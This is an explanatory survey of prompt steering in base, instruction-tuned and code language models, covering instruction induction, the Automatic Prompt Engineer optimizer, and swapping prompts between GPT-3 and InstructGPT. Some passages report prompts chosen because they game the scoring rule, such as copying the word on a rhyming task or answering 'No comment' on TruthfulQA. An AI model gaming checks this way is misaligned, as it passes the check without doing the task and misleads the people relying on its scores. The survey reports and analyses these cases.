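# How base, instruction-tuned and code language models respond to prompts written by people, by themselves and by other models

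## Base, instruction-tuned and code models, and what steering by prompt means

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Steering by prompt means directing the model's output by choosing the words in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Some researchers also use "steering" for directly editing a model's internal states as it runs, which prompting does not do. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), for example, shifts those states along a chosen direction and measures how the answer changes.

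A prompt that works on one model can fail on another. The failure may depend on who wrote the prompt, which model picked it from the candidates, whether it contains worked examples, whether a person can read it, or how developers trained the model following it. These possible reasons are easy to mix up. The usual names for kinds of model describe their training.

### Why a base model may not answer

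Text reaches a model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust its weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the text. A base model has had no later training to follow requests. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats.

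This objective does not distinguish requests from other text. Suppose the prompt is "Name three rivers in France." Such a line often appears in lists of quiz questions on web pages, so a likely continuation is "Name three mountains in Spain." That is a good prediction but useless as an answer. An instruction-tuned model would name the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, says a base model asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might give an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

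The label "base" has become looser over time. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes the company's base models as "not trained with instruction following". But *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model whose later training included instruction data and written-out reasoning, to prepare it for post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained partly on other models' outputs. A result about a base model from 2022 may therefore not carry over to a current one.

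### What later training adds

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which usually combines several methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on requests paired with good responses. After training on enough of these pairs, the model's most likely continuation of a request is a response. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes SFT as the stage that teaches the chat protocol, which includes following a request, calling tools and keeping up a conversation.

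Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce outputs with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also learns from preferred and rejected answers, but *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

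A computer can check the answers to some tasks, such as those in mathematics and programming. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker for such tasks. The reward then depends on whether the output passes the check rather than on a prediction of what people like.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has gone through SFT, and often some of the other training stages. Two such models can have quite different training histories, which matters when asking how each stage affects steering. Ettinger and colleagues apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order to their main models, and also release a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight successive stages.

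OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that instruction tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, because tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Laubrock discusses a related view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, and cites findings that a suitable prompt or a few good examples can draw much of an assistant's behaviour from a base model. Laubrock's own experiments support this view only in part. Post-training left the models' representation of the text largely intact, but it changed processing in early layers and made some judgments considerably better and others worse. If the hypothesis is roughly right, base and instruction-tuned models differ mainly in which prompts bring out their abilities.

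### GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex

Researchers first tested the question in 2022 on three families of OpenAI models. GPT-3 is a base model, with 175 billion parameters (weights) in its largest version, and InstructGPT is its instruction-tuned descendant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers for SFT and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for the reward model. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen opening with worked examples.

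Customers had written many of the test prompts for an early InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, most of which were not phrased as instructions. The preference for InstructGPT hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging for anyone moving a prompt from a base model to a tuned one, but the experiment gave both models the same prompts, so it doesn't show whether different prompts would have suited InstructGPT better.

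Codex is a code model, meaning a language model trained mainly or additionally on source code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. On 164 hand-written programming problems, the largest Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while a GPT model of the same size solved none. Each prompt was the start of a program, with a function's name and arguments followed by a docstring, a plain English description inside the code. Codex continued the file and kept writing further functions unless the software cut it off. In that respect it behaved like a base model, with code in place of web text. Some code models have had instruction tuning as well.

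Much of the early evidence comes from two studies, one by Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (*Instruction Induction*, 2022) and one by Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, 2022). Both groups used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and assumed it was the InstructGPT of Ouyang and colleagues. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a Codex model and tuned it by supervised training on human-written answers and on model outputs that labelers had given the top rating. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), drawing on OpenAI's index, likewise lists reinforcement learning only for the next version, text-davinci-003. So when the 2022 studies compared "InstructGPT" with GPT-3, the two models differed in code training as well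 as in instruction tuning, and the comparison cannot isolate any effect of RLHF.

### Instructions, demonstrations and chat templates

An instruction is text that says what to do, such as "Write the plural form of the given word." A demonstration is a worked input and output, such as "cat" followed by "cats", from which the model has to pick up the task. A prompt can contain either or both. It can also contain neither: Ouyang and colleagues mention prompts that simply open a story about a frog and leave the model to carry on. (They use "demonstration" for a contractor's written answer, which goes into the training data and not into the prompt.)

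A chat template is the fixed set of markers that shows where each system message, user turn and assistant turn begins and ends. Software adds these markers to what the user typed, in the same format used to tune the model. The markers carry no information about the task, but Laubrock cites evidence that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at these tokens. For an instruction-tuned model, a sentence with its template is a different prompt from the same sentence without it. Zhou and colleagues used only plain labels such as "Instruction:" and "Input:" in their 2022 tests, with no chat markers.

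### Writing, selecting and following a prompt

Zhou and colleagues built Automatic Prompt Engineer, a prompt optimizer, meaning a procedure that searches for a high-scoring prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. It gives a proposing model five demonstrations of a task, presented as the outputs a friend produced after receiving an instruction, and the model completes the sentence "The instruction was". By default, the procedure collects 50 candidate instructions this way. A scoring model then tests them on training examples, and an executing model applies the one with the highest average score to new inputs. In most of the experiments, InstructGPT filled all three roles.

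On six tasks, Zhou and colleagues also had Codex propose the instructions, while InstructGPT still scored and executed them. The results nearly matched those with InstructGPT's own proposals. But the scoring step had already discarded the Codex proposals that worked badly on InstructGPT, so the results don't show that InstructGPT follows a code model's prompts about as well as its own. Codex never executed any instructions, so the experiment also doesn't show how well it follows them.

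A prompt written by people can still be shaped by the model it is written for. The opening that helped GPT-3 in the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues came from a small contest. Two of the authors each spent an hour working by trial and error on GPT-3 and submitted their two best attempts. The reward model then scored GPT-3's outputs automatically, and the opening with the highest score won.

A cleaner test is prompt transfer, which means taking a prompt written or selected for one model and using it unchanged on another model that was not used to choose it. Zhou and colleagues also did this, by swapping prompts between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

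### Two yardsticks for a transferred prompt

All such comparisons need a score. Honovich and colleagues introduced execution accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly when it gets a certain instruction and no demonstrations. For an instruction *I*, an executing model *M* and *N* test inputs *x* with correct outputs *y*:

execution accuracy(*I*, *M*) = (number of inputs for which *M*, given *I* and *x*, returns *y*) / *N*

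Some tasks use a more lenient match than exact equality. The score depends on both the instruction and the model that executes it. Honovich and colleagues found that the faulty instruction to add an "s" to each word often yielded correct plurals, such as "lives" for "life", because the executing model did not follow it literally. An instruction can also score well without describing the task. For a rhyming task, the optimizer of Zhou and colleagues selected an instruction to write a function that capitalizes a word's first letter. The model returned the same word, and accuracy came to 100% because the scoring rule accepted every word as a rhyme for itself.

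Two measures show how well a prompt transfers. The gain over default is the model's score with the transferred prompt minus its score with a plain starting prompt. The transfer gap is its score with the transferred prompt minus its score with the best prompt found for that model. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate both measures when someone optimizes a prompt for model A and then uses it on model B to sort film reviews.

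| Prompt used on model B | Score on model B | Against the default | Against B's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain default prompt | 60% | – | −21 points |
| Prompt transferred from model A | 72% | **+12 points** (gain over default) | **−9 points** (transfer gap) |
| Best prompt found for model B | 81% | +21 points | – |

Whether the transfer counts as a success at 72% depends on the alternative. A user who would otherwise type the plain prompt gets twelve more correct answers in every hundred, which is a success. But a company that is moving its product from A to B and wants to know whether it can skip a new search would consider the transfer a failure, because it gives nine fewer correct answers in every hundred than a new search would.

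Each measure also depends on something other than the transferred prompt. If a more thorough search found a prompt that scored 86% on model B, the transfer gap would widen to −14 points. A less thorough search could even make the gap positive. If the default had been a carefully written prompt that scored 70%, the gain would shrink to 2 points. The samples are also often small. Honovich and colleagues held out 100 test inputs per task. At that size, each of the upper two scores in the table has a standard error of about four points, so chance could produce a nine-point gap on a single task.

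Neither measure shows whether the prompt changed the model's behaviour or merely let it do what its training already favoured. In-context steerability is how far a model changes its behaviour to match what the prompt specifies, including behaviour that its training did not favour. For example, a model might sort reviews well under almost any wording but still call the good ones "positive" after an instruction to swap the two labels. It would have high execution accuracy on the ordinary task but low steerability.

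## Which models can write a usable instruction

Honovich and colleagues devised execution accuracy to test whether a language model can infer a task from a few examples and describe it in words, an ability they called instruction induction. Earlier research had tested a different ability, carrying out a task after seeing demonstrations.

### The instruction induction benchmark

The benchmark has 24 tasks. Some are as simple as giving the first letter of a word or adding two numbers. Others involve translating a word, making a sentence more formal or deciding which of two events caused the other.

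Honovich and colleagues made 100 prompts per task, each with its own random sample of demonstrations. Each prompt opens with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs" and ends with "The instruction was", leaving the model to complete the sentence, a format Zhou and colleagues later borrowed for their optimizer. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one instruction. The largest InstructGPT model then executed all the instructions, whichever model had written them.

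A control group of human annotators got the same 24 tasks. On 23 of them, at least four out of five annotators wrote a correct instruction. Their instructions, including the wrong ones, had an average execution accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 43.6% for InstructGPT's and 6.5% for GPT-3's. Smaller versions of both models scored between 3% and 9%.

GPT-3 had still often inferred the task. When it was given five demonstrations and a new input, without being asked to describe the task, it usually gave the right output. The table shows this ability alongside the instructions each model wrote most often.

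| Task | GPT-3's accuracy from five demonstrations | GPT-3's most common "instruction" | InstructGPT's most common instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 97% | "The friend's output was:" | "Write the first letter of each word." |
| Plural | 95% | "The friend's output was:" | "Add 's' to the end of each word." |
| Passive voice | 100% | "The friend wrote the following output:" | Swap the subject and the object (paraphrased) |
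| Antonym | 84% | "The friend's output was:" | "Reverse the input." |

GPT-3's answers are reasonable continuations of the prompt's story about a friend who writes outputs, but they are useless as instructions. A base model continues the text it is given, which is also why it may answer one quiz question with another.

InstructGPT also wrote faulty instructions for some tasks. On the passive voice task, 98% of its instructions were only to swap the subject and object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3's irrelevant line about the friend scored higher on that task, because it often led the executing model to rephrase the sentence in the passive. On the antonym task, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input", and the executing model reversed the letters.

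Honovich and colleagues concluded that a model must be both large and instruction-tuned to write instructions. Their scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the largest tuned model differed from the smaller ones in version and code training as well as size. The smaller models came from OpenAI's "001" series, while the largest was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on a code model.

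The scoring may also be biased, because the executing model had written the best machine instructions and may follow its own phrasing more easily than another model's. Honovich and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that no other model followed instructions as well in their preliminary experiments. That justifies their choice of executing model, but it doesn't remove the possible bias.

Two of their other results are stronger evidence against the objection. They also compared each instruction with human reference instructions using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that doesn't require a model to follow the instructions. People scored 60.0, InstructGPT 44.4 and GPT-3 14.6, which is the same order as before. InstructGPT also did much better with human instructions than with its own, so any advantage from familiar phrasing was smaller than the difference in quality.

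### How Automatic Prompt Engineer searches

Greedy decoding allows one attempt per prompt. Zhou and colleagues designed Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) to make many attempts and keep the best. They treat an instruction as a kind of program and look for the one with the highest expected score:

best instruction = arg max over *I* of E[ *f*(*I*, *x*, *y*) ]

Here *I* is an instruction, *x* an input and *y* its correct output. The function *f* scores what the executing model does with *I* and *x*, and E is the average over the task's possible inputs. Nobody can test every possible instruction, so APE tests a limited set that a language model proposes.

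The proposing model can write an instruction in forward or reverse mode. In forward mode, it reads demonstrations of a friend following an unstated instruction, then writes the instruction at the end. Any model that generates text from left to right can do this. In reverse mode, the prompt begins "I instructed my friend to", followed by a blank and then the demonstrations, and a model trained to fill gaps fills in the blank. Reverse mode is closer to ordinary documents, where instructions tend to come before the work. In both modes, the software samples from the model's probabilities, so repeated runs give different candidates.

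Zhou and colleagues tried two versions of the scoring function *f*. Execution accuracy scores each output 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The other version uses the log probability that the executing model assigns to the correct output, log P(*y* | *I*, *x*), even when the model would return something else. They expected log probability to help distinguish between poor candidates. But across the 24 tasks, execution accuracy on a few examples better predicted accuracy on test inputs, and they made it the default.

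Running every candidate instruction on every training example would take a lot of compute, so APE starts with a small part of the training data and drops the candidates that score below a threshold. It tests the rest on a fresh part of the data, updates their average scores, and runs only the last few on the full training set. In an optional resampling step, a model paraphrases the best candidates and the scoring starts again. Resampling improved the candidates overall for about three rounds, but the top instruction usually stayed the same, so Zhou and colleagues left this step out by default.

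The antonym task shows how the parts work together. Suppose one demonstration pairs the input "won" with the output "lost", and the proposing model returns three candidates. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Output for "won" | Execution accuracy | Probability of "lost" | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | now | 0 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| Write a related word | victory | 0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
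| Write the opposite of the word given | lost | 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The first two candidates have equally low execution accuracy, but the second has a higher log probability. After a few more training words, the third candidate scores highest on both measures and the filter discards the others. Resampling might then produce "Give the antonym of each word", which would replace the third candidate only if it scored higher. In the actual experiment, the best instruction APE found was "to write the opposite of the word given", which reached 83% on the test words. InstructGPT could evidently produce a good instruction for this task, but it wasn't the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding usually missed it.

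Whether a model can write a usable instruction depends partly on how many drafts it makes and whether someone tests them. Zhou and colleagues increased the number of candidate instructions from 4 to 128 on six tasks. Average test accuracy rose with each increase, but by less each time, and reached the level of human instructions at 64 candidates. Smaller and untuned models also produced some good instructions when they had enough attempts, although their typical instruction was worse.

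### How the selected instructions compared with human ones

When InstructGPT carried out the instructions, those from APE had an interquartile mean score of 0.810 across the 24 tasks, compared with 0.749 for those written by people. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of a few very easy or very hard tasks.

Zhou and colleagues also report human-level performance or better on all 24 tasks, which somewhat overstates the result. An earlier version of APE reached human level on 19 tasks, and they then adjusted its settings and ran it again on the other five. Its score on one of these, which asks for the animals in a list of words, rose from 13% to 61%. Three of the five still ended below the human score, by at most one percentage point.

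The choice of human instructions matters more than those small differences. Zhou and colleagues took them from the reference set of Honovich and colleagues, who had checked that each one described its task correctly. Nobody had picked them for their scores on InstructGPT, whereas APE's instruction was the best of 50 candidates. Selecting the best of 50 human instructions per task in the same way would probably have raised the human score too. The result is therefore good evidence for testing and selecting prompts, but weaker evidence that a model writes them better than a person does.

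A second comparison used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Each task came with a human-written instruction. APE's instruction did better on 13 tasks, equally well on four and worse on four. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance, switching to APE's instruction raised the score for counting objects from 2 to 44, but lowered the score for spotting a humorous change to a film or band name from 1.3 to −14.7. Even with APE's instructions, InstructGPT scored below 50 on 19 of the 21 tasks.

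The phrase "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, had worked best among at least nine human-designed phrases that other researchers tested. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, it raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. APE found a longer phrase that begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the answer should be right. This phrase reached 82.0%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it scored 43.0%, compared with 40.7% for the human phrase, and it helped on only six of twelve reasoning tasks. This suggests that APE's advantage shrinks when the human prompt has also been selected from several candidates.

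### High scores without a description of the task

The search can select an instruction that doesn't describe the task. The clearest example is the rhyming task, where an instruction to copy the word gets full marks because the scoring rule accepts every word as a rhyme for itself. Capitalizing the copied word makes no difference, since the software converts answers to lower case before checking them.

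Four of the five instructions that APE selected for this task exploited the rule. Zhou and colleagues then placed demonstrations after each instruction, with these results:

| What the instruction asks for | Accuracy with the instruction alone | Accuracy with demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|
| A word that rhymes with the input | 55% | 61% |
| The input with its first letter capitalized (three wordings) | 100% each | 3%, 7% and 39% |
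| The input in capitals | 99% | 37% |

The demonstrations showed real rhymes, so they contradicted the instructions to copy the word. They improved performance only with the instruction that actually asked for a rhyme. Zhou and colleagues found that performance dropped less when they scored candidate instructions with demonstrations already in the prompt, because the search could then favour instructions that matched the demonstrations.

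The search itself worked correctly. Its objective rewards instructions whose outputs pass the check, and copying the word passed more reliably than rhyming did.

Zhou and colleagues also tested instructions on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When they selected instructions for the share of true answers, the highest-scoring ones told the model to decline many of the questions. With these instructions, 95% of answers were rated true but only 22% informative, because a reply such as "No comment" counts as true but not informative. When they instead selected for answers that were both true and informative, more than 40% of answers met both criteria, compared with about 30% for a human-written prompt. They acknowledge that the human prompt was not carefully chosen.

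Other winning instructions described the task only indirectly. When the task was to find which of two sentences was the cause, APE selected an instruction to write the sentence that comes first in time. It reached 84%, because causes precede their effects. Such an instruction may satisfy a user who wants a prompt that works, but it could easily mislead someone who hopes to learn from it what the dataset is about.

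### Model-written and human-written prompts in 2025 and 2026

Leading models now routinely write usable instructions, and recent studies compare these with expert-written ones for the same model. Prompts that models write without testing still tend to do worse than human ones. Prompts that an optimizer has selected using test results sometimes do better, but the human prompts in those comparisons have rarely been selected the same way.

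In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested prompts that models wrote for themselves, without any selection. They asked seven models to extract measurements of how strongly calcium binds to a heart muscle protein, along with the experimental conditions. They told each model to search the web for advice, draft three prompts and merge them into one. All seven did worse with their own prompt than with an expert's. GPT-5.5 came closest, with 90.3% of items correct against 95.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 32.5 points after skipping the web searches. Accuracy fell most on how the original researchers had made each measurement. On the binding values, GPT-5.5 fell only from 99.2% to 98.1%. The expert's advantage seems to have come mainly from knowing which details of the old papers were easy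 to misread.

AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, often work from longer written guidance. A "skill" is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task. Their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Skills chosen by people, though not necessarily written entirely by them, raised the same agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Poor writing only partly explains why the agents' own skills did worse. Some of these skills contained confidently stated errors, but in other runs the agent never opened the skill, or spent effort writing it that it needed for the task.

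The difference is smaller for the files that describe a software project to coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 programming tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and model-written files lowered it by about 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was (p = 0.038). Using a stronger model to write the file did not consistently improve results.

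Skills written by a model can outperform human-written ones when they are selected by test results. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks. The model solved 45.5% of them without a skill, 42.9% with skills it had written in one go and 56.4% with human-curated ones. The optimizer then had the model diagnose its failed attempts and revise the skill, with up to four candidates per task, which raised the success rate to 60.7%. Curated skills remained ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The method needs an automatic check of whether a task has succeeded, which many kinds of work don't have.

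As with APE, the two sides worked under different conditions. Tao and colleagues tuned each of their skills to a particular benchmark task, while the people who wrote the human skills had to cover a whole class of problems and could not include the solution to a specific one. A person who saw the same failed attempts might also have improved the human skills.

Weak human prompts can make an optimizer look better than it is. In *GFlowPO* (2026), which still uses tasks from the 2022 benchmark, the winning prompts state decision rules that the short manual prompts leave implicit. A person could have added such rules too. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) did so by hand, expanding a one-line prompt to about ten lines. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.62 to 0.71 on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Automated optimization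 added 0.44 on the older Sonnet 3.5 but only 0.02 on Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode, which started with the best score.

Prompt optimizers can fail to improve on even a plain one-line prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimizers, including the newer GEPA, on eight models, starting from a prompt that asked for the single best move in a chess puzzle. Only four of the models improved significantly with any optimizer. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved, while no optimizer raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score. Lesort and colleagues chose the minimal prompt so that every optimizer would start from the same point, and they did not test whether the optimized prompts beat the best prompt a person could write.

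## Swapping prompts between GPT-3 and InstructGPT

The optimizers described so far searched for a prompt for one model and tested it on that same model. Zhou and colleagues also tested the best prompts on a model not used in the search. They ran APE once with InstructGPT in every role and once with GPT-3 in every role, then tested each model with the instructions found using the other.

The swap covered six of the 24 instruction induction tasks: writing a word's opposite, choosing which of two events was the cause, making a sentence passive, giving a word's second letter, judging film reviews and translating words into French. APE had matched human instructions on four of these tasks and done worse on the other two. Zhou and colleagues also tried a human-written instruction for each task.

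Each model performed much worse with the other's instructions, so both transfer gaps were negative. Human-written instructions recovered part of the loss. GPT-3 did far better with its own instructions than with either human ones or InstructGPT's. The paper shows the swapped scores only as bar charts, but it lists GPT-3's accuracy with its own best instruction for each task, which ranged from 36% for finding the cause to 100% for the passive voice.

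Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model that scores candidate prompts should match the model that will run the chosen one. They added that GPT-3 follows human instructions poorly but can write prompts that work for itself, even though these look odd to people.

### The argument that models suit their own prompts

The result invites a broader conclusion, that any model is best steered by prompts it wrote. The argument has three premises:

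1. On these six tasks, prompts that GPT-3 wrote and selected beat human and InstructGPT prompts on GPT-3.
2. The only difference that matters between these prompts is that GPT-3 wrote its own.
3. Other models and other tasks would show the same pattern.

There is some reason to expect this, since a model writes text to which it assigns a high probability. Its wording therefore probably resembles text that was common in its training data, which it should be good at continuing. A stronger claim is that a model has special access to how it will behave. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested a related idea by training models to answer questions about a model's behaviour. Models had no consistent advantage when the behaviour was their own, and general capability mattered at least as much. Predicting behaviour is a different task from writing prompts, so the result applies here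 only by analogy.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports the first premise, at least on average across the six tasks. The other two premises are much weaker. GPT-3 had also selected its prompts, and most of them contained something the competing prompts lacked.

### Who wrote the prompt and who selected it

Isolating the effect of authorship requires changing the model that proposes instructions while keeping the scoring and executing models fixed. Zhou and colleagues did this on the same six tasks, using InstructGPT to score and execute the instructions. Besides Codex, the proposing models included OPT-175B, a base model from Meta about as large as GPT-3, and GLM-130B, which can fill gaps in a text. The table shows InstructGPT's results on five of the tasks with each model's best instruction.

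| Task | Codex | OPT-175B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| Finding the cause | 76% | 72% | 48% |
| Passive voice | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Second letter | 77% | 28% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 91% | 96% | 88% |

On the sixth task, translation into French, OPT's best instruction reached 85% and GLM's 75%. InstructGPT's instructions did best overall on every task except the passive voice, where those from Codex and OPT did better. Zhou and colleagues say that Codex and OPT nearly matched InstructGPT, which seems fair for Codex but generous for OPT, whose best instruction for the second-letter task was to find an input with a missing letter. GLM did worst, and its best instruction for finding the cause was "read each sentence aloud." Zhou and colleagues attribute its poor results to its having been trained to fill gaps with very short text.

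A model that writes good prompts therefore helps, but it doesn't have to be the model that will follow them. In the swap, GPT-3 selected its own prompts, and they did badly on InstructGPT. OPT's prompts mostly did well on InstructGPT when InstructGPT selected them. Both writers were large base models, so the difference probably comes from which model selected the prompts. In another experiment, GPT-3 was one of eight models that proposed instructions, which InstructGPT then scored and executed. For all eight, selection produced better instructions than a single greedy attempt.

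Unlike OPT, Codex may not be fully independent of InstructGPT, since OpenAI built this version of InstructGPT on a Codex model. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which Codex model wrote the instructions, so InstructGPT could have been following instructions from the model it was directly built on.

Similar evidence comes from iPrompt, another optimizer from 2022, which has a model propose short prompts, ranks them by how well they work, cuts the best ones off at a random point and has the model write new endings. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* (2022), which introduced iPrompt, reports that the choice of the model that ranked the prompts mattered more than the choice of the model that proposed them.

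Prompts can also fit one model better than another when neither model wrote them. *The language of prompting* (2023) tested the same prompts on several models, including OPT and its instruction-tuned version OPT-IML. In tests with film reviews, the best prompt for one model often scored more than 20 points lower on another. Authorship cannot explain these drops, because each prompt had the same author whichever model was tested.

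### Demonstrations inside GPT-3's instructions

The prompts GPT-3 wrote for itself were called instructions but weren't actually instructions. The table describes the best prompt for each task and gives GPT-3's accuracy with that prompt alone and with proper demonstrations added after it.

| Task | What GPT-3's "instruction" contained | Text alone | Demonstrations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | Pairs of active and passive sentences, with no description of the task | 100% | 100% |
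| Film reviews | A request to describe a reaction to *Julie & Julia*, then reviews with labels | 91% | 94% |
| Translation into French | A remark about the subject of the verb, then "process" with "procès" | 85% | 83% |
| Antonyms | A wordy description of the task, with no pairs | 79% | 81% |
| Second letter | A request to find a rhyme, then two words with one letter each | 42% | 42% |
| Finding the cause | A request for a short story, then two sentences and the correct cause | 36% | 76% |

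Five of the six contain at least one input-output pair, probably because of how APE collects proposals. An instruction-tuned model tends to write a sentence and stop, but Zhou and colleagues note that models without instruction tuning usually kept writing until they reached the 50-token limit. GPT-3 had just read a list of pairs, so it often continued with more pairs.

When GPT-3 later executed the text, the software put the label "Instruction:" before it and added a new input with an empty output after it. The pairs inside the text had similar labels, so the whole prompt looked like a list of demonstrations with the last answer missing. The instruction induction tests showed that GPT-3 could infer many of these tasks from demonstrations, so it may have copied the pattern and largely ignored the instruction. If so, the swap compared prompts with demonstrations against prompts without them.

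Zhou and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the texts in the table. They make the same point about OPT, noting that some of its instructions contain examples and are therefore closer to prompting with demonstrations.

The scores fit this interpretation only partly. If the text already worked as a set of demonstrations, adding more should change little, and on five tasks accuracy changed by three points or less. But it also barely changed on antonyms, where the text contained no pairs. The antonyms prompt is the best evidence against the interpretation, since GPT-3 reached 79% with a description it had written in words. The second-letter prompt wrongly pairs "defiance" with "a" and "horse" with "e", so perhaps the pairs mainly showed GPT-3 that it should answer with a single letter.

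The same texts might also explain why GPT-3's prompts failed on InstructGPT. An instruction-tuned model is more likely to obey the misleading sentence at the start and write a short story or look for a rhyme. In the rhyming experiment, InstructGPT's accuracy fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues added demonstrations that contradicted the instruction. But example pairs alone do not confuse InstructGPT. It scored 100% on the passive voice task with OPT's winning prompt, which also consisted mostly of sentences and sentence pairs.

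In the iPrompt experiments, the six-billion-parameter base model GPT-J wrote and ranked prompts for judging sentiment. These prompts were 6 or 12 tokens long, too short to fit a demonstration. On four datasets of film reviews and financial news, GPT-J scored between 79% and 88% with its own prompts, while with human-written prompts it averaged between 27% and 66%. A base model's own prompts can evidently beat human ones without demonstrations.

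But GPT-J had again both written and selected its prompts, while the human scores were averages over prompts that nobody had selected for GPT-J. Prompts from a second method, AutoPrompt, also beat the human average on all four datasets. AutoPrompt uses the model's gradients to replace individual tokens in a prompt, so the model never writes the prompt as ordinary text. Searching for a prompt that works on GPT-J was therefore enough to produce an advantage.

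With GPT-J's prompts, text-davinci-002 did better than with human ones on two of the four datasets and worse on the other two. On a set of simple arithmetic tasks, GPT-J itself scored slightly higher with a correct human-written description (54.0%) than with its own prompts (51.5%). So even the first premise does not hold for every base model and task.

### Six tasks and one pair of models

The swap is too small to support a general rule. It involved only one pair of models, which differed in code training as well as in instruction tuning. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results could change the average, and GPT-3's scores with its own prompts varied widely between tasks.

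Zhou and colleagues also ran the swap before they changed APE's settings. When they later reran APE on two of the six tasks with the new settings, InstructGPT's average accuracy with its own prompts rose from 60% to 80% on the second-letter task and from 62% to 100% on the passive-voice task. The InstructGPT prompts given to GPT-3 for these tasks were therefore poor even for InstructGPT. Some of GPT-3's low scores may reflect a weak search rather than a mismatch between the models, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

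### An experiment that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would vary the proposing, scoring and executing models independently. With two models and three roles, there are eight combinations, and Zhou and colleagues tested five of them.

| Proposing model | Scoring model | GPT-3 executes | InstructGPT executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Tested: GPT-3's best result | Tested: poor |
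| GPT-3 | InstructGPT | Not tested | Tested: better than one greedy attempt |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| InstructGPT | InstructGPT | Tested: poor | Tested: good |

The most useful missing case is the one in which InstructGPT proposes, and GPT-3 scores and executes. Let *s*(*p*, *r*, *e*) be the average test score when model *p* proposes the prompts, *r* scores them and *e* executes the winner, with G for GPT-3 and I for InstructGPT. The gap on GPT-3 then splits into two parts:

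effect of authorship = *s*(G, G, G) − *s*(I, G, G)

effect of selection = *s*(I, G, G) − *s*(I, I, G)

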